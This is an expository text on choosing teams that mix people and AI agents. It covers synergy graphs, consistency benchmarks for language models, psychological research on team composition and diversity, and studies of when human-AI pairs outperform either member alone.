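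Liemhetcharat and Veloso tested the method on simulated agents. After learning from the results of pairs and triples, it chose nearly the best team of five from a pool of ten, scoring 99.95 on a scale from 0 for the worst team to 100 for the best. This test was easier because the simulated results came from a synergy graph. When they came from a different model, in which robots performed chains of actions that could fail, average scores were still between 93 and 97.

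The method used 100 results from every pair and every triple. That makes 16,500 results for ten candidates, and 5,600 even for the manager's seven. The simulated agents also kept the same abilities, whereas the abilities of people and AI agents would probably change over that many projects.

The graph gives each ability a spread as well as an average, so it can represent a member whose work is usually good but sometimes poor. This is particularly useful for AI members. To compare teams, the manager chooses how much to penalise the spread. At a cautious setting, a team's score is its average minus 1.28 standard deviations. If Cai and M average 13 with a standard deviation of 4, they score 7.9. Ana and Cai, who average 11 with a standard deviation of 1, score 9.7 and become the better choice.

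### What does a skill score mean for an AI member?

A manager who has seen an analyst read a difficult chart correctly will usually assume that the analyst can read an easier one, and can do it again tomorrow. Those assumptions let the manager use one score as a measure of a whole skill, but they are less safe for an AI system.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups, each with four versions of the same problem. Each model tried every question six times. The researchers used these tries to calculate the model's accuracy on a single try and a much stricter measure, the chance of answering all four versions correctly four times each.

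| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are less than 7 percentage points apart on a single try, but over 29 points apart on the strict measure. Refusals to answer account for about 4 points of the larger gap. Single-try scores are therefore a poor guide to choosing a model for an AI agent that has to get a simple step right every time.

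Some of the drop is arithmetic. If a model had an independent 97.8% chance of being right on each try, it would get all 16 right only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did much better than that because its errors were concentrated on a few questions, which it nearly always got wrong. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed on every try, and half from questions it sometimes got right. A manager can learn not to give M the questions it always fails, but when M gets a question right only some of the time, a successful trial doesn't mean that the next attempt will succeed.

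The results do not show that people are more consistent than the models. On the 136 original questions, people working without tools were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models, but each person tried each question only once, so their score on the strict measure is unknown. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that at least one model had already failed, so the scores probably understate how reliable these models are on everyday questions.

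People and models differ more clearly in which questions are hard for them. Among the questions the researchers first considered, people did worst on mathematics and best on pictures, while models did the reverse. Across 19 narrower categories, those that were easier for people tended to be harder for models (rank correlation −0.64). A manager who gives M a high score for statistics because it solves difficult problems might therefore wrongly assume that it can count the objects in a photograph. Testing a model on one version of a question is also not enough, because failing that version only weakly predicted failing the others.

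The score also depends on the settings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 answers right 35.3% of the time at low reasoning effort and 67.6% at the highest. The manager therefore has to record the model version and settings with any skill score for M, and measure the score again when either changes.

Kelly and colleagues tested single questions, but an agent at work takes many steps and uses other software. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose measuring four things besides accuracy:

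- consistency, whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task
- robustness, whether it copes with reworded instructions or a failing tool
- predictability, whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds
- safety, how often it breaks rules and how much harm results

An agent that completes a task with probability p scores (2p − 1)² for consistent results. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because the manager knows what to expect from both. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

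Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and reported in February 2026 that large gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. Newer models have since improved on at least the simple questions. For example, Claude Fable went from 49.7% to 73.7% on the strict measure between versions 5.1 and 5.2.

Predictability affects the team choice most directly, because it determines how much checking M needs. If M's stated confidence shows Ana which parts of its work are likely to be wrong, she can check only those, and the cost of working with M may stay close to 1. If M's stated confidence is just as high when it is wrong as when it is right, she has to check everything. If that raises the cost above 3, the algorithm will choose Cai.

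## What does psychology say makes a team perform well?

A manager with an accurate score for every candidate still has to combine the members' scores into one number for the team. The synergy graph does this by averaging over pairs. Psychologists have tested several other ways against the results of thousands of human teams, and no single way suits every task.

### Four ways to summarise a team

In psychology, a composition model is a statement of how a quality at one level, such as a person's ability, relates to a similar quality at another level, such as a team's ability (Chan, 1998, *Functional Relations Among Constructs in the Same Content Domain at Different Levels*). A person's ability and a team's ability are different things, so anyone who uses such a model needs a reason for it.

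The usual summaries are the average, the weakest member's score, the strongest member's score and the spread. Suppose three teams have these invented scores for ability:

| Team | Members' scores | Average | Weakest | Strongest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 10, 4, 4 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 2.8 |
| Blue | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Green | 8, 8, 5 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 1.4 |

Green has the highest average, Blue has the best weakest member, and Red has the best member overall. An algorithm could choose any of the three, depending on which of these measures the manager gives it.

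### Steiner's task types

The psychologist Ivan Steiner offered a way to decide between the summaries in *Group Process and Productivity* (1972). He sorted tasks by how the members' contributions combine:

- Additive: the result is the sum of what the members produce, as when analysts each enter survey forms into a database. For teams of equal size, the average is the right summary.
- Compensatory: the team averages its members' separate estimates, for example of next year's sales. Guesses that are too high cancel guesses that are too low, so it helps if members err in different directions.
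- Disjunctive: one success is enough, as when a team looks for the error in a spreadsheet. The strongest member's score matters most.
- Conjunctive: everyone has to succeed. A draft stays confidential only if every analyst keeps quiet, so the weakest member's score matters most.
- Discretionary: the team decides how much weight each member's contribution gets, so no summary is right in advance.

The manager should therefore pick Green to enter the forms, Red to find the error and Blue to keep the secret. A larger project usually contains parts of several types, and each part may need its own summary.

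### Process loss and team size

These summaries estimate what a team could do, which Steiner called its potential productivity. Process loss is the gap between that potential and what the team does:

actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss

Ana and the AI agent produced 10 and 14 reports a week alone but only 20 together, so their process loss was 4 reports a week. Steiner traced such losses to coordination and motivation. Members wait for each other or duplicate work, and some people try less hard when others share the task. A team can also lose the benefit of its strongest member, for example if one analyst finds an error in a spreadsheet and the other two don't believe it is an error.

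Adding members changes both a team's chance of success and the amount of coordination it may need. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of success, independently of the others. On a disjunctive task, where one member's success is enough, a team of three succeeds 94% of the time and a team of five 99%. On a conjunctive task, where every member must succeed, the figures are 22% and 8%. The number of pairs who may need to coordinate rises from 3 in a team of three to 10 in a team of five and 45 in a team of ten.

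Some evidence suggests that these problems grow in real teams. The National Research Council's *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Team Science* (2015) describes a study by Cummings and colleagues of more than 500 research groups in the United States. Larger groups published more, but each extra member added less when the group spanned more disciplines or institutions. In the video game *America's Army*, the most successful arrangement was ten soldiers moving in two groups of five. In their 2018 review, Andrejczuk and colleagues take this as a sign that two teams of five beat one team of ten, but the ten soldiers were still on the same side and could support each other.

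### Ability and personality

Psychologists test a summary by correlating it with team performance. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 means the summary hardly helps predict performance. A meta-analysis combines the correlations from many studies into one estimate.

General mental ability, which intelligence tests measure, is the best-supported predictor of team performance. The National Research Council cites two meta-analyses that found correlations of 0.29 and 0.40 between a team's average ability and its performance.

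The setting also affects which summary of members' traits predicts team performance, as Bell (2007) found in *Deep-level composition variables as predictors of team performance*. In laboratory studies, the ability of the weakest and strongest members predicted performance, as did the team's average emotional intelligence, but personality had almost no effect. In field studies, personality was a strong predictor. Teams did better if their least agreeable member was fairly agreeable, and if their average conscientiousness, openness to experience, collectivism and preference for teamwork were high.

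Laboratory teams may not last long enough for personality to matter. The finding about the least agreeable member resembles what happens in a conjunctive task, since one difficult colleague may be enough to spoil cooperation.

Peeters and colleagues (2006), in *Personality and Team Performance*, found that team performance correlated positively with members' average agreeableness (0.24) and average conscientiousness (0.20). It correlated negatively with how much members differed in agreeableness (−0.12) and conscientiousness (−0.24). A team that mixes careful and careless people therefore tends to do worse than its average conscientiousness would suggest.

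The newest meta-analysis of ability and personality is a dissertation by Qu (2024), *Deep-level team composition predicting team processes and effectiveness*. Ability was again the most robust predictor, whether Qu used the members' average ability, that of the strongest member or that of the weakest. Personality traits had fairly small positive relationships with performance and were more closely related to team processes such as cohesion, conflict and trust. Qu suggests that companies use these findings to develop their existing teams, because choosing members for performance is often impractical. This makes sense for a company with little choice of staff, but it applies less to a manager who already has to divide seven candidates between projects.

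The ability of a team's members does not always predict how well the team performs. Anita Woolley and colleagues gave small groups a range of tasks, in two studies with nearly 700 people. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and the researchers called the general factor behind this pattern collective intelligence. It predicted performance on a later video-game task better than the members' IQs did. According to the National Academies' *Emerging Understandings of Group-Related Characteristics*, Woolley said that adding the members' average or highest IQ barely improved the prediction.

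Groups had higher collective intelligence when their members were better at reading other people's feelings, took more equal turns in discussion and included more women. Two studies are not enough to overturn the meta-analyses on ability, but they suggest that intelligence scores alone can leave out something important. A manager also cannot know how evenly a group's members will take turns before the group meets.

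A team with more talent can also perform worse. Swaab and colleagues, whose work the National Research Council describes, found that basketball and football teams with the highest proportion of top players did worse than teams with a more moderate proportion. A value function that only adds up talent would rank those teams in the wrong order.

### Diversity

Psychologists have reasons to expect that diversity could either help or hurt a team's performance. People with different backgrounds bring more knowledge and ideas, but people also tend to favour those like themselves, which can cause conflict and poor communication.

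*The Effects of Team Diversity on Team Outcomes* (Horwitz and Horwitz, 2007) combined 35 studies and separated two kinds of diversity. Task-related diversity, such as differences in expertise or education, correlated at 0.13 with the quality of a team's results and at 0.07 with the quantity. Demographic diversity, such as differences in age, gender or ethnicity, had no significant relationship with either.

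A much larger meta-analysis has since found even weaker effects. Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024), in *The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance*, searched in 13 languages and combined 615 reports. The correlation with performance was 0.042 for job-related diversity, such as differences in function or length of service, and 0.014 for demographic diversity. The demographic correlation was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out 23 papers with possible reporting errors. They also point out that these findings don't change the moral and legal case for equal opportunities.

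The table compares these results. The third column shows how often, in a random pair of teams, the one with the higher score would do better, assuming scores and results both follow a bell curve.

| Summary of the team | Correlation with performance | Higher-scoring team does better | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average mental ability | 0.29 and 0.40 | 59% and 63% | National Research Council |
| Average agreeableness | 0.24 | 58% | Peeters and colleagues |
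| Average conscientiousness | 0.20 | 56% | Peeters and colleagues |
| Spread of agreeableness | −0.12 | 46% | Peeters and colleagues |
| Spread of conscientiousness | −0.24 | 42% | Peeters and colleagues |
| Task-related diversity (quality of results) | 0.13 | 54% | Horwitz and Horwitz |
| Job-related diversity | 0.042 | 51% | Wallrich and colleagues |
| Demographic diversity | 0.014 | 50% | Wallrich and colleagues |

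A manager who knew every team's average ability and used it to choose between two teams would still often choose the one that performs worse. Choosing by demographic diversity would be about as accurate as tossing a coin.

Diversity's average effect on performance is close to zero, but Wallrich and colleagues found substantial positive and negative effects in different teams. The correlation between diversity and performance was somewhat higher in research and development teams (0.058) than in other teams (0.020). Joshi and Roh, in *The Role of Context in Work Team Diversity Research*, analysed 8,757 teams and found that the effects doubled or tripled once they took account of industry, occupation and type of team. For example, gender diversity went with worse performance in male-dominated occupations and better performance in gender-balanced ones. A value function with one fixed weight for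 diversity would therefore be wrong for many teams.

### Faultlines

Two teams can be equally diverse on every attribute and still differ in how easily they split. The most common measure of diversity in the studies that Wallrich and colleagues combined is the Blau index, which is 1 minus the sum of each category's squared share. A team of two lawyers and two statisticians scores 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5 for profession. If two of the four work in London and two in Madrid, the team also scores 0.5 for location.

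Those scores are the same whether each city has one lawyer and one statistician or both lawyers are in London and both statisticians are in Madrid. The second team has a strong faultline, meaning that several differences coincide and could divide the team into subgroups. In a study described by the National Research Council, Polzer and colleagues found the most conflict and the least trust in teams with two equal subgroups in different countries.

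A faultline may also do no harm. *A Meta-Analytic Integration of the Faultlines Literature* (Thatcher, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) combined 168 studies of 24,953 teams. It distinguishes dormant faultlines, which can be identified from members' attributes, from activated ones, where members see the team as divided. Dormant faultlines had no direct relationship with performance, and their harmful effects depended on activation. An algorithm given only members' attributes can detect a dormant faultline, but its activation depends on later events, such as an argument over which subgroup gets a new assistant.

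### Psychology as an objective function

An objective function is the formula that an algorithm tries to make as large as possible. Andrejczuk, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues (2017), in *Synergistic Team Composition*, built one from psychological ideas about ability, personality and gender. Their method divides a pool of people into teams of roughly equal size that all do the same task. Each team K has the value

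s(K) = λ × proficiency + μ × congeniality

Proficiency measures how closely the members' competences match the task, and congeniality measures the mix of personalities and genders. The weights λ and μ depend on the task. Andrejczuk and colleagues give creative work a higher μ because they expect it to benefit from different personalities. For dangerous work where members must understand each other quickly, they suggest a negative μ, which gives similar people a higher score.

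#### Proficiency

Every person has a level from 0 to 1 for each competence, and the task has a required level for each. The method assigns every competence to at least one member and gives every member at least one competence. It then penalises both shortfalls and excesses. Andrejczuk and colleagues give an example with three members and four equally important competences:

| Competence | Required level | Assigned member's level | Shortfall | Excess |
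|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 (first member) | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 (first member) | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 (second member) | 0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 (third member) | 0 | 0 |

The average shortfall is 0.025 and the average excess is 0.075. With a weight of 0.6 on shortfalls and 0.4 on excesses, proficiency is 1 − (0.6 × 0.025 + 0.4 × 0.075) = 0.955. These skill levels allow partial credit for a near miss, unlike the yes-or-no skills in most team formation algorithms. Penalising excess makes sense if a very strong member could be more useful in another team, but it would be odd for a manager who needs only one team.

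#### Congeniality

The personality scores come from a questionnaire by Douglass Wilde, an engineer at Stanford who adapted Carl Jung's theory of psychological types. It places each person between −1 and 1 on four scales: sensing or intuition, thinking or feeling, extroversion or introversion, and perception or judgment. Congeniality is the sum of four terms:

- the spread on the sensing–intuition scale multiplied by the spread on the thinking–feeling scale
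- a bonus for having someone who is extroverted, thinking and judging
- a bonus for having an introvert
- 0.1 × sin(πg), where g is the share of women, which is largest when the team is half women and half men

The formula therefore uses the spread for some traits and the highest-scoring member for others. Andrejczuk and colleagues also make both personality bonuses proportional to the product in the first term. If all members have the same score for sensing and intuition, that product is zero and so are both bonuses, however well the team meets the other conditions.

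#### The SynTeam algorithm

Coalition structure generation usually adds up the teams' values, but this method multiplies them. Two teams worth 0.9 and 0.3 have the same sum as two teams worth 0.6 each. The first pair's product is 0.27 and the second's is 0.36, so the method ranks the balanced pair higher.

A class of 24 pupils can form eight teams of three in about 9 trillion ways. The algorithm, SynTeam, looks for a good division without checking them all:

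1. Shuffle the pupils and divide them into teams at random.
2. Pick two teams at random and try every other way of dividing their members between two teams. For six pupils, there are nine.
3. Keep the best of these if it improves on the current pair. If it doesn't, occasionally accept it anyway, as the learning algorithm for synergy graphs does.
4. Repeat, accepting worse divisions less and less often, and return the best division found at any point.

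SynTeam doesn't guarantee the best division. Andrejczuk's (2018) thesis, *Artificial intelligence methods to support people management in organisations*, adds an exact method that works for small pools.

#### The test in a school

Andrejczuk and colleagues tried the 2017 model at a state school near Barcelona. SynTeam divided two classes of 24 pupils into teams of three, using only personality and gender. The teams spent a week on a project that covered several subjects, and teachers marked the results. Tutors had predicted how well each team would do. The researchers then estimated the pupils' competences from their school marks, calculated each team's value with different weights, and compared the rankings with the teams' results.

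On a distance scale where 0 means the same order, the model's ranking was 0.15 from the actual one when λ = 0.8 and μ = 0.2. The tutors' ranking was 0.28 away and a random ranking was 0.42 away. The model beat the tutors only when λ, the weight on competence, was above 0.2.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers found the best weights using the same 16 teams they reported the result on, and pupils with good marks in their subjects would probably get good marks for a school project in any team. SynTeam was also designed to make the teams equally congenial, which left less variation for personality to explain. Above all, the test didn't include teams chosen by teachers, so it could measure how well SynTeam predicted performance but not whether its teams did better. Andrejczuk later compared SynTeam with the teachers' method in two classroom experiments, one of them with a programming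 task, and concluded that using competences, personality and gender together improves team composition.

#### Are the personality types sound?

Wilde's questionnaire is a shorter test related to the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator, which sorts people into 16 types. Critics often object that Myers–Briggs splits each scale into two categories, so a slight extrovert counts the same as an extreme one. Wilde's numerical scores avoid this problem, but each score comes from only five true-or-false questions, so one changed answer can move a person far along the scale.

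The evidence that these types help choose teams is also thin. Andrejczuk and colleagues rely on Wilde's own report that the share of Stanford teams winning a national prize tripled in the decade after the university adopted his method. Teaching, students and competitors could all have changed in that time.

SynTeam uses Wilde's personality scales rather than the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability), partly because critics consider the Big Five too broad to predict behaviour accurately. But meta-analyses of personality and team performance mostly use the Big Five, and they offer little support for SynTeam's preference for varied personalities. Peeters and colleagues found an effect of variety only for agreeableness and conscientiousness, and teams whose members differed more in those traits tended to perform worse. Wilde's scales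 do not directly measure either trait, so these results do not refute SynTeam's formula.

### What these models assume about members

Andrejczuk and colleagues state openly that every member in their model is a human. Other assumptions are less visible, because they are so often true of people that psychologists rarely need to state them:

- Stable traits: a score from a test today still describes the member next month, and in a different team. *Past, present, and potential future of team diversity research* notes that diversity research has concentrated on relatively stable attributes. People do learn and have bad days, but they seldom change personality between projects.
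- Separate minds: each member has their own experience and makes their own mistakes. The 94% chance that at least one of three people succeeds depends on this. If all three failed on exactly the same cases, the chance would stay at 60%.
- Limited effort that responds to motives: members get tired, can't give full attention to two projects at once, and decide how hard to work. Conscientiousness would hardly matter if everyone always tried equally hard. Rewards matter too. In a crowdsourcing study that Andrejczuk and colleagues reviewed, balanced teams did best when the most effective members also received individual rewards.
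- A stake in the outcome: members gain or lose something when the team succeeds or fails, such as pay, reputation or, for the pupils near Barcelona, a mark. SynTeam has no term for whether someone wants the team to succeed, because it assumes that members coordinate for their mutual benefit.

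## When do people and AI systems together beat either alone?

An AI member can improve a person's work and still leave the team worse than the AI alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people who saw the AI's predictions 69%. When the researchers then used the same set-up for classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%.

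*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses these results to separate two standards. A team achieves augmentation if it does better than the person alone, as both teams did. It achieves complementarity if it beats both the person alone and the AI alone, as only the bird team did. Augmentation is a sensible goal when the law or safety concerns prevent leaving the task to the AI. A manager who is free to assign the task to either one should want complementarity, since otherwise one of them would do better alone.

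### Error correlation

A team can gain from combining two members' answers only if one member is sometimes right when the other is wrong. Suppose Ana and the AI agent M each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the questions. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would be right on the other 96%.

Error correlation, written ρ, measures how strongly two members tend to be wrong on the same cases. It is 0 if their errors are independent, and 1 if they are always wrong together. For members with error rates e₁ and e₂,

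P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

For Ana and M this comes to 0.04 + 0.16ρ.

| Error correlation | Both wrong | Only one right | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 32% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 16% | 88% |
| 0.8 | 16.8% | 6.4% | 83.2% |

At a correlation of 0.8, a perfect chooser gains only 3.2 percentage points over Ana or M alone, and real choosers gain less. Tossing a coin whenever the two disagree gives 80%, the same as each scores alone. At a correlation of 0.5, a chooser who picks the right member in three out of four disagreements reaches 84%.

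The chooser has a harder job if one member is much better than the other. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared a pair of small, specially trained language models with a panel of experts on 89 research pitches. The models judged 56 pitches correctly, and the experts' majority verdict was correct on 37. At least one side was right on 69 pitches (77.5%), and the error correlation works out at only about 0.03. But the models were right in 32 of the 45 cases where only one side was, so a chooser would have to pick correctly in more than 71% of those cases to beat always following the models.

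### Is there a correlation at which teams stop gaining?

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that if a person's and an AI's errors correlate at or above a threshold, ρ*, no method that combines their answers using each one's confidence can beat the better of the two. A manager could use such a threshold to rule out pairs before trying them, but the paper gives inconsistent versions of it.

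For two members with the same accuracy a, the paper's formula reduces to a²/(1 − a). The threshold is 0.5 at 50% accuracy and 3.2 at 80%. A threshold of 3.2 rules nothing out, because a correlation can't exceed 1. The plain-language summary uses a simpler rule, ρ* ≈ a, which gives a threshold of 0.8 at 80% accuracy. The summary also states that near-perfect members need almost no correlation, but the threshold rises with accuracy under both rules. According to a footnote, the formula is exact only for members close to chance, where the two rules agree. Ana and M are well above chance, so the paper doesn't give a usable threshold for them.

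A strict limit also requires an assumption about confidence. At a correlation of 0.8, Ana and M still disagree on 6.4% of questions, and a chooser who could tell which of them was right would gain some accuracy. Guo and colleagues assume that as correlation rises, both members are unsure in a larger share of their disagreements, so their confidence is a less useful guide to whom to believe.

Their data do support the weaker claim that lower correlation helps. They analysed 4,000 pairs of a person and an AI sorting images into 16 categories. The predicted threshold for this task is about 0.19. Pairs below their threshold gained 4.2% on average over the better member, while the rest gained 0.3%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Gains were also larger when one member's confidence was a much better guide to its accuracy than the other's. The theory covers only ways of choosing between two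 finished answers, so Ana and M might still do better by talking and reaching a third answer.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Ana reads a sales report and expects a good year. An AI system also predicts a good year, and Ana becomes more confident. If the system based its forecast on the same report, she has counted one piece of evidence twice. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

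*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of how much it can matter whether a person and an AI draw on independent evidence. One person in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. After one flag, the chance that the patient is ill is 6.5%. After two flags based on independent evidence, it is 83.1%. But if the AI's flag only repeats what the doctor saw in the same X-ray, the chance is still 6.5%, and a doctor who overlooks this will be far too confident that the patient is ill.

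In their model, the person and the AI each hold some clues from a common pool. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person combines the two estimates as if no clues were shared, and the expected squared error is

1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

Here τ_A is the precision of the AI's information, meaning 1 divided by its variance. T is τ_A plus the precision of the person's information plus the precision of what was known beforehand. The first term is the error if nothing overlapped, and the second is the penalty for overlap.

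The table shows the model's results for an overlap of 0.6, with a precision of 1 for both the person's information and what was known beforehand. Lower results are better.

| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Together, ignoring overlap | Together, allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

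The weak AI makes this person slightly worse. The person and the AI that matches them do better together than either does alone, while the strongest AI does better without the person. Someone who allowed for the overlap would get the best result in every row, so the losses come from how the person uses the AI's information.

When the overlap is below one half, adding any AI improves on what the person does alone. Above one half, adding a weak AI makes the result worse. Above a second cut-off, 0.75 with the numbers used here, the pair never beats both of its members. Amin and colleagues also conclude that if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better, the AI alone eventually does best. They expect the overlap to stay roughly constant between generations of AI that draw on the same kinds of sources, but they leave measuring it to future work.

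If the model is right, an AI's score when working alone is a poor predictor of its value in a team. An agent that gets better at reading the reports Ana already reads will score higher alone but may add very little to her work.

### When nobody knows how good the AI is

A manager often has to use a new model before anyone has checked its predictions on the task. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a person in this position can use the AI and be certain of an improvement on average. Two conditions are enough:

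- The AI's predictions must have at least some known minimum relationship with the truth.
- The AI's errors must not be positively correlated with the person's.

The method first removes the part of the AI's prediction that could be predicted from the person's own. It then adds a conservatively small share of the remainder to the person's prediction. If the person's and the AI's errors are positively correlated, a guarantee is still possible, but it requires a more accurate AI or a less accurate person. Byun and Wilder see this as a move towards replacing the person.

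They tested whether real predictions meet the second condition, using OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, and found that neither of two benchmarks met it. The baseline error correlation was 0.963 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events with 7,383 human forecasts, and 0.216 on forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments.

Changing the model's instructions rarely solved the problem. The correlation turned negative in only one of 12 combinations of instructions and tasks, when the model had to argue against the obvious answer about the social science experiments. In that case, adding its predictions cut the squared error by about 6% compared with the best use of human forecasts alone. Asking the model to predict and correct human errors on ForecastBench raised the correlation to 0.995.

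The ForecastBench figure probably exaggerates how alike the forecasters are. When an event they all thought unlikely happens, they are all wrong in the same direction, even if they reasoned differently. Models newer than GPT-5 may behave differently. A team that fails the condition can still gain from the AI, but nobody can guarantee it in advance.

### What the experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, which is in units of standard deviations. On average, teams of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

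| Experiments | Team compared with its better member (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | 0.19 (not significant) |
| Person better than AI | 0.46 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 |

In more than 95% of the teams, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which would explain why adding a person improved results on the bird task but worsened them on the hotel reviews. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

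The AI systems in these experiments are now outdated. AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so more teams probably fall into the group that did worst. But people now also use AI far more for writing and coding, where the early results were better. Only three of the experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, which is how a manager would probably want Ana and M to work. Their average result was positive (0.22) but far from statistically significant.

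The comparison is also demanding because it measures the pair against whichever member turned out to be better. A manager who doesn't know in advance whether Ana or M is better might reasonably prefer the pair.

#### Feedback and learning

People in most of these experiments had little chance to learn when they could rely on the AI. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only ten papers included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case.

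In the version revised in August 2026, teams with feedback did slightly better than their better member (g = 0.12) and teams without it did slightly worse (g = −0.17), but either result could be due to chance. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers. Teams with feedback then did better than their better member (g = 0.30), although the margin of error still included zero, while teams without it did clearly worse (g = −0.31). An explanation may help only if people can find out whether it led to the right answer.

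None of the experiments varied feedback directly, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. The figure for explanations with feedback also comes from just 24 results. Still, an analyst who works with M for months might learn things that no 30-trial experiment could reveal. The analyst would need to hear how the work turned out, and M would need to stay the same model long enough for those lessons to be useful.

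#### A measurement from 2026

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured both how much people and AI could gain from each other and how much they did gain. It collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether a statement was deceptive or an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three people, working without help and deciding by plurality vote, were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right on 65.3%. Always choosing the correct answer when either the group or Sonnet had it would have scored 78.0%.

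The researchers first tried two ways of giving people help from an AI. One showed three possible answers with reasons, and the other split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers the AI was confident about. On items that the AI got right alone, people's accuracy rose by 7.3 points with the first method and 11.5 with the second. On items that it got wrong, their accuracy fell from about 36% to about 21% with both methods. People's answers became more like the AI's, so they corrected fewer of its mistakes. Different people took part with and without help, which leaves some doubt about whether the help caused these changes.

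Shi and colleagues also tried letting a program choose between the person's answer and the AI's. Across 260 combinations of tasks and methods, the best program in each scored on average 0.3 points below the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found that choosing by the AI's confidence beat both people and AI alone at fact-checking. Such a program can therefore work, but Shi and colleagues found no version that worked reliably across tasks.

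The 12.7-point gap between Sonnet and a perfect chooser is probably larger than a manager would find in everyday work. Shi and colleagues picked tasks that models often got wrong, because combining people and AI gains little when either is nearly perfect alone.

### Diverse teams and copies of the best agent

Unlike an analyst, M can be copied, so a manager can fill a team with copies of the best agent. Lu Hong and Scott Page's work on diversity suggests that this would be a mistake. Their paper *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) reported that a team of randomly selected problem solvers did better than a team of the best ones.

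Their simulation places 2,000 points on a circle and gives each a random height. A solver is a list of three step lengths, such as 12, 4 and 13. It moves forward by one of these steps whenever that takes it higher, and stops when none of them does. The next solver then starts from that point. A team of ten randomly chosen solvers found higher points than a team of the ten solvers that did best alone.

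In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Thompson repeated Hong and Page's simulation. Three of the ten best solvers in one run used the same step lengths, 6, 10 and 17, in different orders. These three get stuck in the same places, so a team gains nothing from having more than one of them. Yet Hong and Page's measure of diversity compares the lists position by position, so it counts 10, 6, 17 and 17, 10, 6 as completely different. When Thompson chose teams with the highest possible diversity score, they did worse than the typical random team.

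Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which assumes that every solver sometimes gets stuck, that all the solvers together never do, and that several copies of one solver achieve no more than a single copy. A large random team is almost certain to include every kind of solver and therefore to succeed. A large team of the best performers from a much larger pool consists almost entirely of copies of the single best solver, so it sometimes fails. Thompson objects that this conclusion is little more than a restatement of the assumptions. The theorem is also useless for hiring, because a company can't hire several copies of the same applicant.

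However, a company can run fifty copies of M, so this objection is much weaker for AI members. Copies can still add something, contrary to the assumption that they add nothing, because language models usually vary their answers a little and copies can divide up the work.

Other critics doubt that much can be learned about real teams from the models. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports a replication and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when it does. Experiments with people have also had mixed results. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, Krause and colleagues confirmed the prediction when people guessed the number of marbles in a jar, but not when the same people solved a statistical problem.

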